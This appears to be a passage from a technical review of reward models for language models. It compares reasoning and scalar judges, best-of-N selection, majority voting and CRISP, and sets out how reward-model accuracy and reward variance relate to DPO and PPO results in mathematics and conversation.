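| Tokens saved by the last method | 39.1% | 22.3% | 6.2% |

On average, selective reasoning was as accurate as constant reasoning, used 22.5% fewer tokens and took 27% less time. The model skipped reasoning on 39% of the comparisons. In 64 of the 14,632 comparisons, it kept a wrong immediate verdict that reasoning would have corrected. The saving was smallest on JudgeBench, which has the hardest questions and the fewest confident verdicts.

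On JudgeBench, reasoning corrected a wrong immediate verdict in 25.7% of comparisons but also turned a right one wrong in 18.1%. Every JudgeBench comparison has a correctness label, so reasoning can introduce errors even where answers can be checked.

RM-Bench's easy comparisons favour models with a style bias, because the correct answer is the longer or more formatted one. Scalar models score higher than reasoning models on these comparisons, which Wu and colleagues take as evidence that scalar models do better on simple tasks. In Chen and colleagues' results, the scalar model INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B scored 91.8% on easy comparisons and 44.8% on hard ones, where the wrong answer looks better. The best RM-R1 model, which reasons first, scored 89.5% and 76.7%. The scalar model's 2-point lead on easy comparisons is therefore likely to come from its style bias, which also puts it 32 points behind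 on hard ones.

### Results on human preferences

PandaLM is the best evidence that reasoning helps even where answers can't be checked, because its labels come from people and RRM can be compared with DirectJudge, a control with the same base model and training data. Reasoning raised agreement with the human labels by 2.6 points at 7B and 2.1 at 32B. With 16 votes, RRM's lead grew to 5.6 and 3.5 points, but DirectJudge gave only one verdict per pair.

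These gains are smaller than those on Reasoning, and on a set of 1,000 pairs a gain of 2 points would be within sampling error. Still, models of both sizes improved. Some of the gain may come from things a judge can check, such as whether an answer followed the user's instructions.

RM-R1's 7.1-point gain on RMB is larger but is weaker evidence about human preferences, because RMB's labels come from GPT-4. Training on the distilled reasoning alone raised the RMB score by 5.1 points over training on the same roughly 9,000 pairs without reasoning, but raised the RewardBench score by only 0.2. Imitating the judgments of Claude and o3 may simply have brought RM-R1's judgments closer to those of another strong language model.

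Two other models that reason before judging, J1 and DeepSeek-GRM, have results on Arena votes. J1's developers used reinforcement learning to train Llama models to reason this way. When the majority of 32 verdicts was taken, J1-Llama-70B scored 88.1% on the MATH pairs in PPE, according to *Reward Reasoning Model*, compared with 73.1% for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. On human votes, *Diffusion Reward Models* reports 66.3% for J1-Llama-70B, while Frick and colleagues measured 64.3% and 65.3% for the Llama model with two sets of instructions. The gain is about 15 points in mathematics and 1 to 2 points on votes. These figures come from different papers, and the Llama model may not be exactly the one J1 started from, so the small difference on votes is uncertain.

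Similarly, J1 beat the scalar model Athene-RM-70B by 9 points on the MATH pairs and matched it on votes.

Reasoning helped DeepSeek-GRM-27B little, even in mathematics. With 32 sampled judgments, it scored 69.4% on the MATH pairs, only 3 points above Gemma-2-27B, a general language model of the same size. Its accuracy on votes was 64.7%, below Athene's. A model can write a judgment before giving a score without checking the solution.

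J1's small gain on votes does not show whether reasoning helps outside mathematics. Mathematics accounts for 16% of the votes, so a 15-point gain there and none elsewhere would have raised overall accuracy by 2.4 points, slightly more than the 1 to 2 points observed. The whole increase could therefore have come from mathematics, or from a smaller gain spread over every subject. Separate scores for mathematical and other votes, from the same model with reasoning on and off, would distinguish these explanations.

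## What happens when the reward models are used

Measuring a reward model's accuracy takes less compute than the test it substitutes for, which is using the model to select answers or train a policy and checking whether the answers improve. Accuracy predicts the results of selection fairly well. It predicts the results of training less well because those also depend on how widely the scores are spread and how well the reward model suits the policy.

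### Choosing among 16 answers

Malik and colleagues tested how well 113 reward models, whose scores on RewardBench 2 ranged widely, selected answers. The policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, generated 16 answers to each prompt from seven benchmarks, and each reward model picked one of the 16. The benchmarks covered mathematics (GSM8K and MATH), programming, difficult reasoning tasks, factual recall, precise instructions and general chatbot requests.

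A reward model's average score on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the average score of the answers it picked. Scores on the mathematics part of the benchmark predicted results on GSM8K, MATH and the programming tasks especially well. Scores on the Focus part were weaker predictors, probably because none of the seven benchmarks directly measures whether an answer addresses the question.

A correlation over such a wide range mainly shows that good reward models select better answers than poor ones. It is weak evidence for ranking two models a few points apart. The experiment also measures correctness more than preference. Only the chatbot requests, from AlpacaEval 2, require a judgment of which answer is better overall, and a language model makes that judgment.

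### Where selection fails in mathematics

Even a reward model that outperforms others can do worse than majority voting, which needs no reward model. In mathematics, majority voting samples many solutions and returns the most common final answer. *Fixing the Broken Compass* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) compared it on MATH500 with best-of-N selection, in which a reward model scores N solutions and the highest-scoring one is returned. With ten solutions per problem, best-of-N selection beat majority voting by less than 5 points for most policies. For the policy Qwen2.5-3B, all four reward models did worse than majority voting. The samples contained a correct solution much more often than either method selected one, so the policies' ability to solve the problems was not the main limit.

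The next table shows accuracy on MATH500 in a later experiment from the same paper. The scalar reward model is Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, and the process reward model is Skywork-o1-PRM-Qwen-2.5-7B.

| Method | Qwen2.5-3B as policy | Llama-3.1-8B as policy |
|---|---|---|
| One solution | 46% | 38% |
| Majority vote | 64% | 57% |
| Best-of-N, scalar reward model | 65% | 47% |
| Best-of-N, process reward model | 61% | 62% |
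| CRISP, scalar reward model | 70% | 49% |
| CRISP, process reward model | 76% | 67% |

For the Llama policy, choosing answers with the scalar reward model was 10 points worse than taking a vote. The same reward model ranked 70% of the MATH pairs in PPE correctly, so pairwise accuracy well above chance does not guarantee that a reward model is worth using for selection.

Li and colleagues sorted problems by how often the policy solved them in ten attempts, then sampled 32 solutions to each. Majority voting did better on the easiest problems and best-of-N on the hardest. Suppose 26 of the 32 solutions to an easy problem are right. Majority voting is certain to choose the right answer, while best-of-N fails if the reward model gives any of the six wrong solutions the highest score. If only four solutions to a hard problem are right and 12 share the same wrong answer, majority voting fails,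 but best-of-N succeeds if the reward model gives one of the four the highest score.

Larger samples also caused more errors, as the reward models increasingly dropped a right solution for a new, wrong one. The highest-scoring wrong solution usually had a final answer that appeared fewer than five times in the sample. Li and colleagues suggest that reward models learn from a narrow range of paired answers and score unfamiliar mistakes inaccurately. This pattern is partly expected, since many wrong answers are rare anyway. But more random sampling from the policy, which produces more unusual solutions, also lowered best-of-N accuracy, while the majority vote stayed accurate except at the most random settings.

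Their remedy, CRISP, adds up the scores of all solutions with the same final answer. If ten solutions reach the right answer with an average score of 0.6, their total is 6. A single odd solution scoring 0.95 would win under best-of-N but lose under CRISP. CRISP also samples in rounds, starting new solutions from the opening steps of high-scoring ones, and stops early if all the solutions agree. With the process reward model, it raised accuracy by 15 points for the Qwen policy and 5 for the Llama policy without making the reward model itself more accurate.

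Majority voting and CRISP are hard to apply to conversation, because two replies to an open request rarely share a final answer. A developer who wants to select the best reply therefore relies more on the reward model's score for each one.

### Nine policies and 12,190 human votes

Frick and colleagues tested whether a reward model's accuracy on PPE predicts how much people like a policy trained with it. They used 7,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, 500 from the training part of MATH and 500 from a general-knowledge test. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 answers to each prompt. Nine reward models scored the answers, and the researchers built a separate set of training pairs from each model's scores. In each pair, the chosen answer was the one with the highest score, and the rejected answer was the one at a randomly drawn rank. The researchers used the same ranks for every reward model.

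They trained nine copies of the Llama model on these sets by direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts a policy to make chosen answers more likely relative to rejected ones. For six days in September 2024, Arena visitors compared the nine policies and three unmodified Llama models without knowing which was which. They cast 12,190 votes, and the researchers converted these into Arena scores with the Bradley-Terry model. Here are the results for seven of the nine reward models:

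| Reward model | MATH pairs | All PPE votes | Arena score of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 79% | 66.6% | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 71% | 64.6% | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 73% | 62.1% | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 68% | 59.1% | 1200 |
| No further training | – | – | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 70% | 62.4% | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 63% | 56.6% | 1173 |
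| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 65% | 59.3% | 1172 |

Each Arena score has a margin of error of about 10 points. The best policy scored 38 points above the starting model, so it would win about 55% of votes between them. Four of the nine reward models, including InternLM2-20B-Reward, which is not in the table, produced policies that scored slightly below the starting model.

Accuracy on PPE's human votes was the best predictor of the Arena scores overall, and MATH was the best of the five correctness tests. In the published figures, the correlation between accuracy on the MATH pairs and the Arena score is 0.75, but with nine reward models the 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.9. The experiment is therefore too small to establish that either human votes or MATH predicts better than the other. The two are also hard to separate because the nine models' scores on them are closely correlated.

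The votes had an advantage as a predictor because they came from the same website as the final evaluation and most of the training prompts. When the researchers adjusted the Arena scores for length and formatting, the votes became slightly less predictive but the correctness tests did not, so part of what the votes predicted may have been style.

Other measures predicted Arena scores less well. Among these nine reward models, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to produce policies with lower Arena scores. How well a reward model ranked PPE's 20 language models was almost unrelated to its policy's Arena score. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, for example, ranked them almost as voters did but produced one of the weakest policies. DPO learns from individual pairs, so errors that cancel out in a ranking of models still end up in the training data.

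A reward model's weakest categories predicted the outcome better than its average. Frick and colleagues divided the vote prompts into six categories, such as mathematics, coding and instruction following, and rescaled the scores to make the categories comparable. Accuracy near the bottom of a model's range correlated with the Arena scores at up to 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit any weakness in a reward model during training. If so, a model with a high average could still have a weakness in mathematics or conversation that matters later. However, they tested several ways of combining the categories on nine models, so the best combination may have done best partly by chance.

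The training method limits how far these results apply. All the answers came from the starting model, and the reward models scored them once, before training. The policies therefore could not find new answers that a reward model wrongly scores highly, as they can when it keeps scoring new answers during training.

### Reinforcement learning with 17 reward models

Malik and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm in which the reward model scores new answers throughout training. They trained Tulu 3 8B SFT in 17 separate runs, each with a different reward model. Before PPO, Tulu 3 8B SFT averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks. Tulu 3 8B DPO, an existing model trained on the same preference data as many of the reward models, averaged 60.3, and the best PPO policy scored higher than that.

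Poor reward models produced poor policies, but policy quality soon levelled off as reward-model accuracy rose. Reward models with RewardBench 2 scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies about as good as Tulu 3 8B DPO.

Results dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy started from different models. Reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct often failed to improve the Tulu policy, even though both descend from the same pretrained Llama model. They gave worse results than similar reward models built on Tulu, despite being more accurate on PPE Correctness. Performance also fell with reward models trained only on the Skywork pairs, whose prompts differ from those used in PPO. The gap remained when Malik and colleagues weakened the penalty for drifting from the starting policy.

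They advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own base model instead of using the finished reward model. But a mismatch is not always harmful. InternLM2-7B-Reward, which is not built on Llama, produced the third-best policy in the PPE experiment, though that experiment used DPO, which may be less sensitive to a mismatch.

Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.55 between scores on RM-Bench and the performance of policies trained with PPO. This is weaker than RewardBench 2's correlation for selection and is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.07).

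### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

One reason accuracy can fail to predict the results of reinforcement learning is that it ignores the size of the gaps between scores. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied the effect of reward variance, which measures how far apart a reward model's scores are for answers that the policy is likely to write. For a prompt $x$ and two answers $y$ and $y'$ drawn independently from the policy $\pi$, it equals half the average squared gap:

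$$\text{Var}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim \pi}\big[(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))^2\big].$$

Suppose a policy writes one of three answers, each with probability 1/3, and two reward models score them as follows:

| Answer | Reward model 1 | Reward model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| Middle | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Worst | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| Pairwise accuracy | 100% | 67% |
| Reward variance | 0.00007 | 0.127 |

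In a simple policy with one adjustable number per answer, reinforcement learning changes each number in proportion to the answer's probability times the difference between its score and the average score. For the best answer, this product is 1/3 × 0.01, or 0.003, with reward model 1 and 1/3 × 0.50, or 0.167, with reward model 2. After one step with a learning rate of 1, the probability of the best answer rises from 33.3% to 33.4% with reward model 1 and to 39.1% with reward model 2. Reward model 2 is less accurate but trains the policy faster because it scores the best answer well above the other two, and its one mistake involves only those two.

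Multiplying all of reward model 1's scores by 50 would remove its disadvantage, so Razin and colleagues put the reward models on a common scale before comparing them. Variance can still be low on that scale if a reward model's only large gaps involve answers the policy rarely writes, such as the gap between sensible replies and gibberish. GRPO, the algorithm used to train RM-R1, rescales rewards in a way that would largely cancel a uniform narrowing of the gaps like the one in this example.

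Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer, other things being equal. They also prove, for simple policies like the one above, that training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model and fast with an almost completely inaccurate one. The best reward model can also differ between policies, because they tend to write different answers. This may help explain the mismatch in the Tulu experiment, though Malik and colleagues did not test that explanation.

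The same effect occurs with a rule-based checker in mathematics. The checker gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so if the policy solves a problem with probability $p$, the variance of the reward is $p(1-p)$. This is 0.25 for a problem the policy solves half the time and about 0.01 for one it solves 1% of the time. The checker is equally accurate on both problems, but the policy learns much more slowly from the second.

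To test the theory on real language models, Razin and colleagues treated the scores of an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true quality of an answer. The policy was Pythia-2.8B, a small language model. They trained five reward models on ArmoRM's preferences, using different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from UltraFeedback. They made a sixth by narrowing the gaps between ArmoRM's scores without changing their order.

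| Reward model | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an equal mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM with narrowed gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The version with narrowed gaps raised true quality more slowly than less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of passes through the data, a trained reward model worked better than ArmoRM. With longer training, true quality levelled off sooner under the imperfect reward models and sometimes began to fall, because the policy had learned to exploit their errors.

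Across the six reward models, the gain in true quality after one pass had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. The negative correlation is partly due to the inclusion of a reward model built to be accurate and slow. An average of variance and accuracy was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.94. In a separate test of four public reward models, training with the highest-variance model produced the largest gain in that model's scores but not the largest gain in true quality, because the model was inaccurate.

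A second problem with benchmark scores is that they can overstate accuracy if the policy writes differently from the benchmark's fixed set of answers. The last two columns of the table show a similar gap. The reward model trained only on UltraFeedback answers was 76.2% accurate on that kind of answer and 58.7% on the policy's.

Low variance in the reward scores doesn't affect best-of-N selection, because selection uses only the order of the scores. A perfectly accurate reward model always picks the best answer, even if that answer scores only slightly higher than the others. This may be one reason RewardBench 2 predicted the results of best-of-N selection better than those of PPO.

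### Varying the prompts and the reward separately

When researchers compare a policy trained on mathematics with a rule-based checker to one trained on conversation with a reward model, both the prompts and the source of the reward usually differ. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, varied the two separately. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a pretrained model from Alibaba, with PPO on 5,000 prompts at a time and kept the other settings almost identical.

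The mathematics prompts came from MATH, and the chat prompts came from UltraFeedback. A third set contained web questions with known answers, mostly about science and engineering. The reward came from either a checker or Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which had no access to the known answers. For the web questions, the checker was a small language model that compared final answers.

The researchers tested mathematical performance on several benchmarks, including MATH500 and harder problems from the AIME competition. They tested conversation on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, in which another language model, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, compares each reply with one from a version of GPT-4. AlpacaEval 2 corrects for reply length.

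| Prompts | Reward | MATH500 | AIME | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 71.6% | 7.7% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics | Checker | 79.8% | 14.3% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8% | 12.5% | 34.3% | 65.8% |
| Web questions | Checker | 77.6% | 12.1% | 35.1% | 65.9% |
| Web questions | Reward model | 78.6% | 11.4% | 47.8% | 73.7% |
| Half mathematics, half chat | Reward model | 78.6% | 12.9% | 54.0% | 76.6% |
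| Chat | Reward model | 79.2% | 11.7% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

All the trained policies scored similarly in mathematics. The policy trained on chat with the reward model solved only three fewer MATH500 problems than the one trained on mathematics with the checker. The gap on AIME was larger, with the checker-trained policy 2.6 points ahead. Every policy in the table also improved at programming, gaining between 19 and 26 points on HumanEval.

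Conversational performance depended on both the prompts and the reward. With the checker, AlpacaEval 2 scores were 35% or below. Replacing it with the reward model raised scores by 4 points on mathematics prompts and 13 on web questions, where answers can differ more in ways other than the final result. With the reward model, scores rose further as the prompts became more open-ended.

Training on chat therefore brought nearly the full gain in mathematics, while training on mathematics brought only part of the gain in conversation. Yin and colleagues found the same pattern with an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model, which scored 81.0% on MATH500 and 63.6% on AlpacaEval 2 after training on chat, and 82.4% and 35.6% after training on checked mathematics. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the gains in mathematics were smaller but again similar across kinds of training.

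The gain in mathematics came mainly from fewer reasoning errors. Wrong reasoning accounted for 26.6% of the starting model's answers on MATH500 and 20.0% after chat training, while correctly reasoned answers in the wrong format fell from 1.8% to 0.8%. Mathematical prompts in the chat set do not explain the gain, since only 4.4% of the chat prompts, or about 220, were about mathematics or statistics.

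A likelier explanation is that training brought out ability the starting model already had. Before training, it solved a third of the AIME problems at least once in 32 attempts. After one pass through the prompts, the four policies tested at that stage already scored between 75.6% and 77.2% on MATH500. But the study has no run with a meaningless reward, so it can't show how much of this gain depends on accurate scores.

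The conversation results come from automatic judges, which may favor the same kinds of replies as the reward model. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge, the chat-trained policy's lead over the policy trained on checked mathematics shrank from 31 to 13 points on AlpacaEval 2. The chat-trained policy also kept its lead on Arena-Hard after a correction for length and formatting.

Training first on mathematics with the checker and then on chat with the reward model gave scores of 83.2% on MATH500 and 80.3% on Arena-Hard, but only 48.8% on AlpacaEval 2. Two runs of the same mixed training with different random seeds differed by up to 2.1 points on most benchmarks, so small differences between methods are unreliable.

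Yin and colleagues also repeated the chat training with two smaller reward models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, which allows a check on how much the reward model's accuracy matters. The table shows each reward model's accuracy alongside the results of the policy it trained.

| Base of the reward model | RewardBench 2 mathematics | PPE votes | Policy: MATH500 | Policy: AlpacaEval 2 | Policy: Arena-Hard |
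|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 69.4% | 69.1% | 78.6% | 54.0% | 80.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 80.0% | 53.5% | 81.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.6% | 77.3% | 79.2% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

The largest reward model was 8 points more accurate in mathematics than the smallest, but the policy trained with it was only 0.6 points better on MATH500. The largest reward model was also about 8 points better at predicting votes, and its policy scored 7 points higher on AlpacaEval 2 but slightly lower on Arena-Hard. The two Llama-based reward models worked well with a Qwen policy under PPO, so using a reward model and policy from different model families does not always cause the failure that Malik and colleagues saw.

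### Transfer in a policy and transfer in a reward model

The asymmetric transfer in this experiment occurred in the policy. The reward model's weights stayed fixed during training, so its accuracy in mathematics and conversation did not change. Training a policy on scores for chat replies can improve its mathematics because the same weights produce both kinds of answer. If high scores reinforce working through chat requests carefully, the policy may also work through equations more carefully.

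A reward model has a different task, and learning which replies people like may not help it find a wrong step in a mathematical solution. To measure transfer, researchers have to train the model on one kind of preference pair and test its accuracy on the other kind, as the experiments that changed its preference data did.

The policy's gain is also weak evidence that preference data about conversation is enough for mathematics, because some of the Skywork reward model's training pairs were about mathematics and may have influenced how it scored reasoning in chat replies.
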